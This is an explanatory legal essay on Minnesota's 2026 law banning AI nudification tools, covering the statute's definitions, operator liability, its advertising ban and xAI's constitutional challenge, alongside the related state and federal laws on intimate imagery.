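# Minnesota's 2026 Ban on Nudification Technology: What It Says and Where It Came From

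## Nudification tools and the laws that already existed

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, House File 1606, is a 2026 state law on software that turns ordinary pictures of real people into realistic fake nudes. It applies to whoever owns or controls the software, whereas most earlier American laws on such pictures apply to the individuals who make or share them. The law defines nudifying as altering or generating a realistic image or video so that it shows an identifiable person's intimate part that the original did not show. A nudification tool is any website, app, program or service that can do this. The fakes are one kind of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which also includes real nude and sexual pictures. Minnesota already had laws on sharing both real and fake images before it passed one on the tools.

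### What the tools do

A user gives a nudification tool a photograph of someone, even an innocent one such as a yearbook portrait, and within minutes the tool returns a picture of the same person apparently naked. It keeps the face from the original and replaces the clothes with bare skin using a generative model, a program that has learned from many images how to produce new ones. The picture does not show the person's actual body, but it causes harm because it looks as if it does.

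Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 nudification websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2024). They found that some of the sites would render the person in sexual positions as well as undress them, and that 19 of the 20 specialized in pictures of women.

Using a nudification tool takes no skill, which is fairly new. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe the face-swapping programs of the 2010s as requiring technical expertise and giving uneven results. Today's tools run a much stronger model behind a simple website or app, and the user needs only a photograph. The company that runs the website may not have built the model, and Ding and colleagues report that the sites do not disclose which model they use.

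Many of the tools are made only for nudifying pictures and are advertised that way. Others are general image editors, face-swap programs or clothes-changing tools from the fashion trade, which will produce the same pictures if their makers have not built in safeguards. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers both kinds. Its researchers counted 181 websites that would nudify an uploaded picture of a real person, with a combined total of more than 40 million unique visitors a month. They looked only at sites that ordinary search engines turn up, so the true number of tools is probably much higher. General-purpose AI chatbots can also be used to nudify pictures, including Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

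The two kinds pose different problems for a legislator. Closing a site that only nudifies images of people deprives the public of nothing useful. A rule that covers a general image editor also affects a product with millions of lawful uses, and its maker may object that a minority of users are to blame.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that a person using a dedicated tool generates the picture in private, and that posting it is a separate, later act. A chatbot that answers inside a social network can combine the two steps, because its reply is itself a public post. The laws that Minnesota and Congress wrote before 2026 fit the public post much better than the private picture.

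### Minnesota's laws on sharing intimate images

The older of Minnesota's two laws covers the nonconsensual sharing of real sexual images, often called revenge porn. A 2016 act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 126--S.F.No. 2713*, created both a crime and a civil claim. The criminal statute, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Private Sexual Images*, makes it an offense to intentionally disseminate an image of an identifiable person who is engaged in a sexual act or whose intimate parts are exposed. The prosecutor must show that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that the person did not consent to its dissemination, and that someone obtained or created the image in circumstances where the person could reasonably expect privacy. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the statute against a free-speech challenge in *State v Casillas* (2020).

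That last element, the expectation of privacy, fits fakes badly. If someone makes a fake nude from a portrait that a woman posted publicly, it is hard to say that she expected privacy when she posed for it, and her intimate parts were never exposed. In 2023 legislators therefore created a parallel crime and civil claim for sexual deepfakes in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*. The act defines a deepfake as a recording or image that is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows an individual's speech or conduct, and whose production depended substantially on technical means. Intentionally disseminating one is a crime if it realistically presents someone else's intimate parts, or artificially generated ones, as those of an identifiable person, or if it shows that person in a sexual act. The act drops the privacy requirement but still requires that the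 defendant knew or should have known of the lack of consent.

Liability under the 2023 act depends on dissemination, which the criminal provision defines as distribution to one or more persons other than the individual in the deepfake, or publication in any publicly available medium. Sending a fake to a single friend is enough, and posting it on a website brings the heavier of two penalties. Showing the picture only to the woman it depicts does not count. The act treats the making of the picture as irrelevant, and proof that she agreed to its creation is no defense for sharing it.

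The 2023 act also did little about the companies involved. Its criminal provision protects internet services from liability based solely on content that someone else provided. A prosecutor might argue that a nudification site distributes a fake when it delivers the finished picture to the customer, because the customer counts as another person. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the operator did so intentionally and knew or should have known that the particular woman pictured had not consented, even though perhaps no employee ever saw the picture.

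### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress followed in May 2025 with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery and requires platforms to remove it.

The offense covers anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" either an authentic intimate image or a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image made or altered by technical means that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Where the forgery shows an adult, the government must prove four further things:

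- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting;
- the content is not a matter of public concern;
- the publication caused harm, or the defendant meant it to.

Those conditions do not apply when the person depicted is a minor. The government must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish is a separate offense if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress.

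Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that, under the word's ordinary meaning, a court could hold that emailing a picture to one other person does not publish it. At least one federal court has read publishing more broadly, though under a different section of the same statute. If the narrow reading prevails, the federal offense will require wider sharing than Minnesota's, which covers sending an image to one person.

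Since May 19, 2026, the removal duty has applied to "covered platforms," which are public websites and apps that mainly host users' posts or regularly deal in nonconsensual intimate imagery. Email services and broadband providers are exempt. A person depicted in an intimate image posted without consent can send the platform a signed written request. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty.

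Whether the removal duty covers fakes is not quite settled. The criminal provisions mention digital forgeries separately, while the removal provisions refer only to "intimate visual depictions", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could conclude Congress left fakes out. The opposite reading seems stronger, since the act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC has acted as if fakes are covered. Soon after enforcement began, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, objecting that they gave victims no way to request removal of images appearing on their platforms. A company could have resolved that complaint by setting up a working request process, while continuing to nudify photographs.

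The penalties under the state and federal provisions are as follows.

| Provision | Who can be liable | Maximum penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota crime, real images (2016) | Anyone who intentionally disseminates the image | Gross misdemeanor; three years in prison and a $5,000 fine if an aggravating factor is present, such as posting on a website, intent to profit or intent to harass |
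| Minnesota crime, sexual deepfakes (2023) | Anyone who intentionally disseminates the deepfake | The same |
| Minnesota civil claim, sexual deepfakes (2023) | Anyone who disseminates the deepfake knowing that the person did not consent to its public dissemination | Damages, the sharer's profits, legal costs, and up to $100,000 more, which the act calls a civil penalty although it goes to the plaintiff |
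| Federal publication offense (2025) | Anyone who knowingly publishes online | Two years in prison where the image shows an adult, three where it shows a minor, plus fines, forfeiture and restitution |
| Federal offense of threatening to publish a fake (2025) | Anyone who makes the threat for a listed purpose | 18 months in prison where the image shows an adult, 30 months where it shows a minor, plus fines |
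| Federal removal duty (in force 2026) | Covered platforms | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

### Making without sharing

Suppose a woman learns that a man she knows has copied photographs of her from her social media account, put them through a nudification tool and kept the results on his computer. Several Minnesota women were in roughly this position when they asked legislators for the 2026 law.

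The real-image statute does not apply, because the nudity is not real and he has distributed nothing. The 2023 act describes exactly this kind of picture, but both the act and the civil claim that goes with it require dissemination. The federal offense requires publication, and he has not published the pictures. Threatening to post them in order to frighten her or extract money would also be a federal crime, but he has made no threat. No platform holds a copy, so she has nowhere to send a removal request.

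A law against sharing can fail a victim even when the man who made the pictures did share them, because she may be unable to prove it. If he sent them in private messages, the proof is on devices and accounts that she cannot search. Molly Kelley, one of the women, said in MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban*, "The burden is on us to show dissemination of these images", and added that victims sometimes don't have that evidence. According to FOX 9's *‘Nudified’ photos victimized Minnesota women who now hope for change*, police told the women they would have to prove that someone had intentionally shared the pictures.

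The gap mainly affects adults. Other federal statutes deal with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual imagery of minors, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves the imagery they already cover to them.

Pictures that never leave a hard drive can do more damage than a defender of the older approach might allow, because the people shown may learn that the pictures exist and not know who has seen them. The defender could also argue that firm penalties for publishing will in time discourage people from making such pictures, and there is a little evidence on this point. In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and soon afterwards a leading site for sexual deepfakes shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares what users posted on three other sites with a statistical estimate of what they would have posted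 had neither event occurred. Output on all three stayed at or above the estimate. This is an early and rather weak test, because the bill was not yet law when the House voted, the removal duty was a year off, and the method cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the shutdown. Still, it offers no sign that the prospect of penalties for publishing was enough to cut the supply.

Like Minnesota, most states had not regulated the tools themselves. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on AI-generated intimate imagery, from 44 states, and found only five that explicitly address technology companies or their products. Two of those five deal with removing or reporting pictures already online.

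### What Minnesota added

The 2026 law, published as the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, prohibits operators from letting a user access, download or use a tool to nudify an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising or promoting such a tool. Tools that require real technical skill of the user are exempt. The law applies whether or not anyone shares the resulting picture. The person depicted can sue the violator, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. This penalty is paid to the state and doesn't require a criminal conviction.

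The law did not make it a crime to create a fake nude. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5310* (2026), would have made it a felony to intentionally create one without the person's consent, with up to five years in prison. It reached the Senate on May 17, 2026, but did not advance past a first reading. The man in the example above still commits no offense under any of these statutes as long as he keeps the pictures to himself, but the woman can now sue the operator of the tool he used.

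Gov. Tim Walz signed House File 1606 on May 7, 2026, and it took effect for claims arising on or after August 1. By then xAI had sued to stop it. A federal court in Minnesota denied xAI a temporary restraining order on July 31 and, on September 4, a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the lawsuit (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). On October 2 a federal appeals court halted enforcement while xAI's appeal is pending (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

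## What counts as nudifying an image

House File 1606 forbids only conduct connected with nudifying, which subdivision 1 defines. The enacted definition has two conditions, and an image or video must meet both to fall under the law. First, someone must alter or generate it "to depict an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person. Second, the result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe that the intimate part belongs" to that person.

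The first draft, the Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1119* (2025), joined its two conditions with "or" and mentioned only altered images. Taken literally, it would have covered a crude paste-up that nobody would mistake for real, and perhaps even an ordinary nude photograph, which is realistic without any editing. An amendment of February 19, 2025, from the Minnesota Senate (2025), changed "or" to "and" and added "or generated". The addition matters because a generative model may produce a new picture based on the upload instead of editing it, and an operator could have argued that such a tool does not alter images.

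### The intimate part and the original picture

The act takes its list of intimate parts from the definitions for Minnesota's sexual-assault crimes, in section 609.341, subdivision 5. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) gives the list as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast" of a human being, without distinguishing men from women.

The intimate parts covered by the nudification law go well beyond genitals. People show their inner thighs in running shorts, and men show their chests at the beach. The Minnesota Legislature's *617.292 Definitions*, part of a statute on material harmful to minors, defines nudity more narrowly. Its definition covers bare or thinly covered genitals, pubic areas and buttocks. It also covers the female breast below the top of the nipple and, in one case, covered male genitals. A shirtless man is not nude under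 section 617.292, but he may be showing an intimate part under the nudification law.

The list is broad partly because the legislature wrote it for crimes of touching. A law against groping has good reason to protect the inner thigh, and it makes little difference whether the victim is wearing trousers. But the list was not written to settle when a picture "depicts" a body part. A photograph of a woman in a sweater shows the shape of her breasts. If that were enough to depict them, undressing her with a nudification tool would often depict nothing new, and the law would miss the conduct it was passed to stop. "Depict" must therefore mean something like showing the part bare. How bare is unclear, because the definition has no rule for sheer fabric or for a bikini top that covers most of the breast, whereas section 617.292 deals with both. The 2025 drafts used "reveal", which pointed a little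 more clearly to uncovering.

As introduced, the Senate bill used the narrower list of intimate parts from the 2023 civil claim for sexual deepfakes. In March 2025, the judiciary committee of the Minnesota Senate (2025) recommended replacing it with the list from section 609.341. The breadth was therefore a choice, although the committee may have been thinking more about bare breasts and buttocks than about thighs.

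The definition also compares the result with the original, so the same finished picture can count as nudified or not depending on the picture the user started from. If a plastic surgeon simulates the result of an operation on a photograph of an unclothed patient, the simulation reveals no new body part, but the same result made from a photograph of the patient clothed would count as nudified. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes the similar point that a photograph of someone who goes topless in public does not trigger the law, because the camera recorded what was there.

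The comparison misses some sexual alterations. For example, a man might use software to alter a real nude photograph of a former girlfriend so that it shows her in a sexual act. If the original already showed every intimate part that appears in the result, he has not nudified it, however degrading the new picture is. A separate 2026 bill on sharing such images, also before the Minnesota Legislature, would have covered this case because it included pictures that newly show a person engaged in a sexual act.

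Face-swapping does not raise this difficulty. The software puts a woman's face on a performer's naked body, and the woman's own photograph did not show the intimate parts, even though the performer's did. The realism condition then depends on whether the body appears to be the woman's.

### The identifiable person and the realism test

*Bill Summary H.F. 1606* (Pampuch, 2026), a House analyst's digest dated March 10, lists only three defined terms in the bill: intimate part, nudify and technical skill. The enacted law adds a fourth, "identifiable individual". A person is identifiable if they can recognize themselves in the image, if someone else can recognize them, or if personal information displayed with the image reveals their identity.

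A person counts as identifiable even if only she can recognize herself in the image, for example by a tattoo or her bedroom wall when her face is out of the frame. She also counts if people can identify her only from information displayed with the image, such as a name typed underneath. The law does not apply to pornography with wholly imaginary subjects, because an invented person is not identifiable. It makes no exception for politicians or other public figures.

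The standard for realism is objective. A plaintiff does not have to find anyone who was deceived, because the question is what a reasonable person would believe. The definition does not specify how much this reasonable person knows. A customer of a nudification site knows that the nude is fake because he ordered it, and the friend he sends it to may know as well. If that knowledge counted, hardly any picture would meet the standard when it was created, and the law would be close to useless. The sensible reading is that a court should judge the picture by how it looks and ignore what a particular viewer knows about its origin. On that reading, a small "made with AI" label would not help an operator either.

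This matters for satire, where the state's argument depends heavily on viewers recognizing that they are looking at a joke.

### Consent, purpose and sharing

The word "consent" does not appear in the act, though press accounts often add it. The Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026) described a ban on apps and websites that make fake sexualized pictures of people without consent. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the host introduced the law in much the same way. But the guest, First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff, said that the law applies whether or not the person in the image agreed, and that this is probably the most important difference from many other laws on such images.

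Press accounts are wrong about what a plaintiff or the attorney general has to prove, though they describe the law's purpose well enough and cover most of the pictures it would stop.

The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026) shows that legislators knew how to write a consent requirement. This criminal bill, posted three days before the governor signed House File 1606, copies the definition of nudify almost word for word but adds that the offender must know or have reason to know that the subject did not consent. A court asked to read the same requirement into House File 1606 would have to explain why the legislature left it out. House File 1606 borrows its list of intimate parts from section 609.341, but not the definition of consent in the subdivision just before it. That definition would offer little help anyway, because it covers only agreement to perform a sexual act with someone.

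There is a practical case for omitting a consent exception. A website cannot tell whether the user is the woman in the photograph, her husband or a stranger, so an exception might let every user get around the law by ticking a box. RAINN, which runs a national sexual-assault hotline, told House members that in one study, fewer than half of nudification apps asked whether the subject had consented. But without an exception, the law also covers images of people who did agree.

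The definition does not require a sexual purpose, so it applies whether the user wanted to humiliate someone, arouse himself or illustrate a medical lecture. xAI objects that the act makes no exception for images with political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that the public can still create all such images by other means, since the law restricts only a type of technology. That is accurate, but the office thereby concedes that an image's purpose doesn't affect whether it counts as nudified.

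Sharing is irrelevant too, because nudifying is a "process" and is complete once the picture exists. On September 4 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office loosely described the law as "banning the publication of AI-nudified images" when it announced that the law remained in effect, but publication is not an element. The state's lawyers had been more exact three weeks earlier, when they argued in a footnote that Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, disseminates a nudified picture as soon as it gives it to the user, and that the injury to the subject's dignity happens at that moment. The claim about dissemination is rather strained, and the state does not need it because the law does not require publication.

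### Nudity and swimwear

The clearest case is a teenager who uploads a classmate's prom photograph and gets back a convincing nude. The software has nudified the image because the new picture shows body parts that the original did not, the classmate is recognizable, and the body looks like hers. xAI and the state disagree least about this case. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reports that xAI does not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of such pictures without consent, and that xAI's terms of service forbid users from nudifying people. xAI objects that the law holds the toolmaker responsible and covers many other pictures.

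Swimwear is a harder case. A user might upload a photograph of a colleague in a suit and ask to see him in swimming briefs, or her in a bikini. Almost any such garment leaves the inner thigh bare, and many show part of the buttocks or breast. The wording of the definition covers the result if it looks real, and it also seems to cover a change from trousers into short running shorts.

xAI treats this as proof that the definition is too broad, since it catches images that contain no nudity in any ordinary sense. The state accepts the reading and defends it. In the view of the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the law protects a person's choice about which parts of the body to present to the world in a particular image. A competitive swimmer who poses in a speedo has made that choice. Someone photographed fully dressed has not, and a tool that puts that person in a speedo takes the choice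 away.

The state's account of the harm is persuasive, at least for pictures made against someone's will. xAI itself has treated such edits as a problem. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized pictures from Grok, the company announced that it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. The state's account is weaker as an explanation of the statute, because it rests on the person's choice, which the statute does not mention. If a customer uploads her own picture to a retailer's virtual fitting room to see how a swimsuit would look, she has chosen the edit, but the fitting room still nudifies her photograph under the statute's wording.

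### Politicians, cartoons and satire

xAI's most quotable examples are men without shirts. News From The States describes one from the complaint: an AI-generated picture, posted by President Donald Trump, of himself, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. On xAI's reading, the bare chests are intimate parts, because the list includes the breast. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* mentions another, in which Gov. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, appear as sumo wrestlers.

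The simplest case is a realistic picture of a politician shirtless at a podium, made from a photograph of him in a jacket. Whether the law covers it depends on whether a man has a "breast" in the statutory sense. The wording favors xAI, because the list refers to a human being, and section 617.292 uses the phrase "female breast", so the legislature specifies "female" when it means only women. But few people would call a man's chest his breast, and a court might prefer the everyday meaning to avoid an absurd result.

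xAI gave the example of a politician depicted as a shirtless strongman. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that such satire is perfectly acceptable if the satirist makes it without the automatic tools that people regularly use for harmful pictures. It suggested Photoshop, relying on the technical-skill exemption, and added that viewers could more easily identify the result as fake. The office did not argue that a bare male chest does not count as nudity, so its answer assumes that an AI tool that produced the strongman image would be nudifying.

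The state also argues that satire falls outside the definition. In July, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) maintained that the law "implicitly exempts parody and satire", while the August brief said that it "fully exempts" them. Both use the same reasoning. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) and *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court treated parody as speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. A nudified image has to be realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe that the body part is the subject's. The state concludes that no image can be both a parody and a nudified image.

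The argument works for an obvious cartoon. If a newspaper artist's software draws a senator naked with a head twice the size of his body, no reasonable person would think the body was his, so the software has not nudified an image. xAI's objections do not depend on claiming that it has.

It works much less well for satire that looks like a photograph. The cases on parody concern whether an audience would take a message as a factual claim, while Minnesota's test concerns the narrower question of whether a body part seems to belong to someone. A viewer of the reflecting-pool picture may see at once that the scene is a joke and still think the president's chest looks about like that. Kosseff, speaking to MPR News, read the law as covering satire and parody, including satire of public officials.

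The state might respond that viewers can tell from an absurd setting that the whole picture, including the chest, is fabricated. That argument would exempt the sumo wrestlers, but it would also exempt a photorealistic nude of the classmate if the boy had the software place her on the moon, which the state can hardly want. Nor can the state rely on a caption or the website's reputation, because such context would also excuse the output of most nudification sites. A court would have to find some principle in the statute's words to consider the viewer's knowledge when the subject is a senator but ignore it when the subject is a victim.

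The two answers also conflict. If the definition left out all satire, a satirist would have no reason to switch to Photoshop. The strongman passage fits the text better, and on that reading the law restricts some realistic satire made with easy-to-use AI tools. This doesn't settle whether the law is unconstitutional.

### Adults who edit their own photographs

If a woman uploads a clothed picture of herself and asks for a nude version, this meets every part of the definition, even though she is the user and agreed to it. Read literally, the law would let her sue the operator over the picture she requested, though she would struggle to show any damage.

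xAI reads the law the same way and complains that it covers images to which the subject consented or which the subject made. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office calls this a misunderstanding, but its explanation comes close to agreeing. An adult who wants a nude photograph of herself, it points out, can undress and take one. Someone who wants a nude of a partner can ask. The result is a nude photograph of a consenting subject either way, and the law forbids only the use of harmful technology to get it.

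To support this, the state cites *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court considered a law against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The challengers imagined a fifth-grade teacher who wanted to extract a clip from a DVD for a lesson. The court was not persuaded, because the teacher could play the disc and skip to the right scene.

The comparison is fair for the woman with a camera, who loses little beyond some convenience. In other cases, the substitute is a different picture. A camera cannot show a patient how her body may look after surgery. An actor may agree to a digitally created nude scene to avoid undressing in front of a film crew, so taking a real photo would defeat the purpose. (A studio's effects artists might fall under the technical-skill exemption, but an actor using a simple app would not.) The fitting-room customer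 wants to see a swimsuit before she buys it. The teacher in *Green* ended up showing the class the same film, but these people would have to give up the image they wanted.

The state maintains that the vast majority of AI-nudified images in the legislative record are not consensual, and nothing suggests that uses like the actor's and the patient's make up more than a small share of all nudification. Even so, these two examples show that the state's reply is incomplete.

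### Images with no source photograph

Some generators don't need an uploaded photo. A user can type the name of a famous singer and ask for a nude, and the model composes one from what it learned in training. The singer is identifiable and the picture may be entirely convincing. But the definition requires a body part that does not appear in "an original unaltered image" of the person, and it is unclear what counts as the original when the user hasn't supplied one.

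One answer is that there is no original, so no comparison is possible and the software has not nudified anything. On this view, "generated" refers to new pictures or videos that a tool makes from an existing photograph. The other answer is that any ordinary photograph of the singer will do. The enacted text has "an" original where the 2025 amendment had "the" original, which ties the finished picture less closely to any particular source.

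The problem with the looser reading is that almost everyone has been photographed with clothes on. If any clothed photograph could serve as the original, the comparison would exclude almost nobody, and even a harmless edit to a beach picture of the topless sunbather would count as nudifying, because some other picture shows her in a coat. A court could reasonably avoid this by using the source photograph where there is one and the person's ordinary photographs where there is not, but the definition does not include that rule.

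The state's descriptions differ on whether nudifying requires a source photograph. In its August brief, the state says the law applies only when someone nudifies a photograph of a person who had chosen to cover up, which implies that a source photograph is needed. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), a press release issued four days later, describes products that take a real person's "likeness" and synthetically generate images of intimate parts. A likeness need not come from an uploaded photograph. xAI likewise seems to assume that a generated image can qualify, because it uses the reflecting-pool picture without identifying the photographs behind it.

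The singer suffers much the same harm whether or not there was an original picture, which is a good reason to prefer the broader reading. But the penalties are heavy, and an operator could fairly argue that it had little warning that the law applied without an original, since the law's test compares every picture with one.

### Who decides what the words mean

No court has yet interpreted the definition. When Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a preliminary injunction on September 4, he relied on the balance of harms and xAI's failure to show irreparable injury. He called the constitutional issues complex and, Gizmodo reports, promised to consider them fully later. The appeals court's October 2 order was a single sentence without reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

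The Minnesota Supreme Court has the final say on what a Minnesota statute means. In a footnote about the term "intimate part", the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the federal court must look to any narrowing interpretation the state supreme court has given or might give. Without clear guidance, the office argued, the federal court should certify the question, which means formally asking the state supreme court to answer it.

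Through certification, the Minnesota Supreme Court could settle several of the hard cases. It could decide that "breast" excludes a man's chest, or that "depict" requires more bare skin than a swimsuit shows. Either ruling would narrow a word already in the text, but to make consent matter, the justices would have to add a requirement that the legislature omitted.

The attorney general's readings are a poor substitute for such a ruling. The office can decline to pursue the makers of the reflecting-pool picture, but the people shown in a nudified image can also sue, and the act does not require them to accept the state's view of parody. On swimwear, the state has so far defended the broad meaning of "intimate part", though the same brief raises the possibility of a narrower one.

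## Who is bound, what is forbidden and what is exempt

Subdivision 2 of House File 1606 contains three prohibitions. Two apply to an operator, meaning a person or company that "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". An operator must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. The remaining prohibition, on advertising or promoting a nudification service, applies to everyone.

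### Operators and users

A user who requests a nudified image does not violate the rules for operators. If a boy uses a website to nudify a classmate's prom photograph, only the website's operator has broken this law, although the boy may break others by sharing the picture. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reads the law the same way, and said in August that the penalty falls on the platform and "not on individual users".

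The act forbids operators from allowing people to access, download or use nudification technology, but many accounts give the impression that it forbids people from doing these things. MPR News (2026) reported that the law would ban "the use, advertisement and dissemination of nudification technology". Even *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), a summary by the House's nonpartisan analysts, begins by describing a bill that prohibits the "access, download, or use" of the technology, though its later account of subdivision 2 is exact. The mistake is easy to make because all three words are in the act.

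One tool can have several operators, because anyone who owns or controls it is an operator. For example, a nudification website may run on a model that another company built. Whoever runs the website controls it and is clearly an operator. If the other company's computers produce each picture, that company is probably an operator too, because it owns software that people use to nudify images. Even if its only user is the website, not the website's customers, it would be nudifying images on the website's behalf, which the law also forbids.

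Without the rule against nudifying for a user, a service could accept photographs by email, have an employee run the software and send back the results, then argue that no customer had accessed or used anything. The rule also seems to cover someone who runs the software at home and makes pictures for paying customers. The act does not seem to cover someone who makes them only for himself, because it treats the operator and the user as different people, and the attorney general's statement about individual users supports that reading. A very literal reader might still say that he allows himself to use the tool.

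### Advertising and promotion

The advertising ban begins "No person may", so it covers marketing agencies and people who earn a commission by referring customers. It may also cover a student who posts a link to a nudification app in a group chat and urges friends to try it. Advertising is the only way an ordinary user could violate the act.

The ban's obvious target is nudification tools. RAINN told a House committee in March 2026 that these tools advertise on mainstream social media with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want".

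The advertising ban is harder to apply to general-purpose products, because it depends on what the service does, not on what the advertisement shows. xAI's complaint lists coloring pages and restored family photographs among the uses of Grok Imagine. If a company uses a film about restoring old photographs to advertise a chatbot that will also nudify pictures on request, then under a literal reading of the act, the film advertises a forbidden service. So does every other advertisement for the chatbot until the company stops it from nudifying. A court might decide that "promote" means promoting the nudification itself, but the act does not contain that limit.

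In defending the law, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites two federal appeals court decisions that upheld bans on advertising drug paraphernalia. In *Casbah, Inc. v. Thone* (1981), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, upheld a ban that included advertisements only partly meant to promote paraphernalia. *Weiler v. Carpenter* (1982) concerned advertisements for objects "designed or intended for use as drug paraphernalia". These cases support applying Minnesota's ban to a site that only nudifies images. They give less support for applying it to a general image editor, because both cases depended on the purpose of the advertisement or object, and Minnesota's ban does not.

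### Liability without knowledge

Subdivision 2 applies without proof that the defendant knew, intended or should have foreseen anything, although laws against harmful conduct commonly require such proof. It also has no safe harbor, a provision that protects a company if it has taken certain precautions. An operator might forbid nudification in its terms of service, block suspicious requests, check every picture before releasing it and expel offenders, but nothing in the act excuses the operator if one user still obtains a realistic nude. Kosseff told MPR News that this is "basically strict liability", which means liability without fault.

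An operator could argue that it did not "allow" what a user did by defeating its filters. But "allow" can also mean failing to prevent something, as when a landlord allows a building to decay, and that sense fits the rest of the act at least as well.

The narrower meaning of "allow" would also do little to protect a chatbot company, because the rule against nudifying on a user's behalf does not contain that word. A chatbot company runs the model on its own computers and returns a finished picture, so it arguably nudifies for the user even when it has tried to refuse. The narrower meaning would be more useful to a company whose software runs on the customer's machine. The state did not propose this meaning in its August brief, where it defended liability without knowledge instead of denying that the law imposes it.

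xAI objects that the law treats a company that fights nudification like one that sells it. It says that it has even sued some users who got around its blocks. At a hearing on August 19, its lawyer Robert Dunn told the court that Minnesota could add a safe harbor for platforms acting in good faith, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Kosseff summarized the company's commercial argument: if it faces a penalty of up to half a million dollars per image regardless of what it does or knows, it has no business case for offering the technology in Minnesota. The US Justice Department took no position on the injunction but pointed out that federal law on the same harm requires a person to act knowingly.

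The state's reply relies on xAI's own numbers. The company reported suspending 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sending more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that these numbers prove xAI can identify and count illegal uses of Grok Imagine but has failed to stop them, and that the company cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" about the natural consequences of its technology. Janine Kimble, an assistant attorney general, told the court that terms of service are not enough because "the repercussions only happen after the fact". Before a user faces any repercussions, somebody has to see the picture, report it and find it, and the user has to be within a court's reach.

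This is a good answer to xAI but a weaker defense of the statute. It shows that the company knew it had a problem, and the act can be violated without that knowledge. A small firm whose filters stopped all but one attempt would have violated the same rule, though a court could set its penalty below the maximum.

The state's better argument is that knowledge would be hard to prove. Nudification sites work automatically, so most owners would escape liability if a plaintiff had to prove that the owner knew about her picture. That is a strong reason not to require knowledge of each picture, but it does not justify rejecting every safe harbor. A safe harbor based only on terms of service would be useless, because a site built for nudifying could post the same terms. One for operators that test their filters and promptly fix failures would be much harder to abuse, and the state does not explain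 in its brief why it would not work.

Texas chose a middle course. Levy and Ortutay report that an operator there is liable if it knew the person depicted had not consented, or if it fails to remove the picture promptly after being told about it.

Rep. Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author in the House, described the target as "a defective product that shouldn't exist" in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. Under product law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without any proof of carelessness, but the injured person still has to show a defect. Minnesota's law has no equivalent requirement. An app made to undress people would fail almost any test for defects, but a general image editor that one determined user has tricked might pass.

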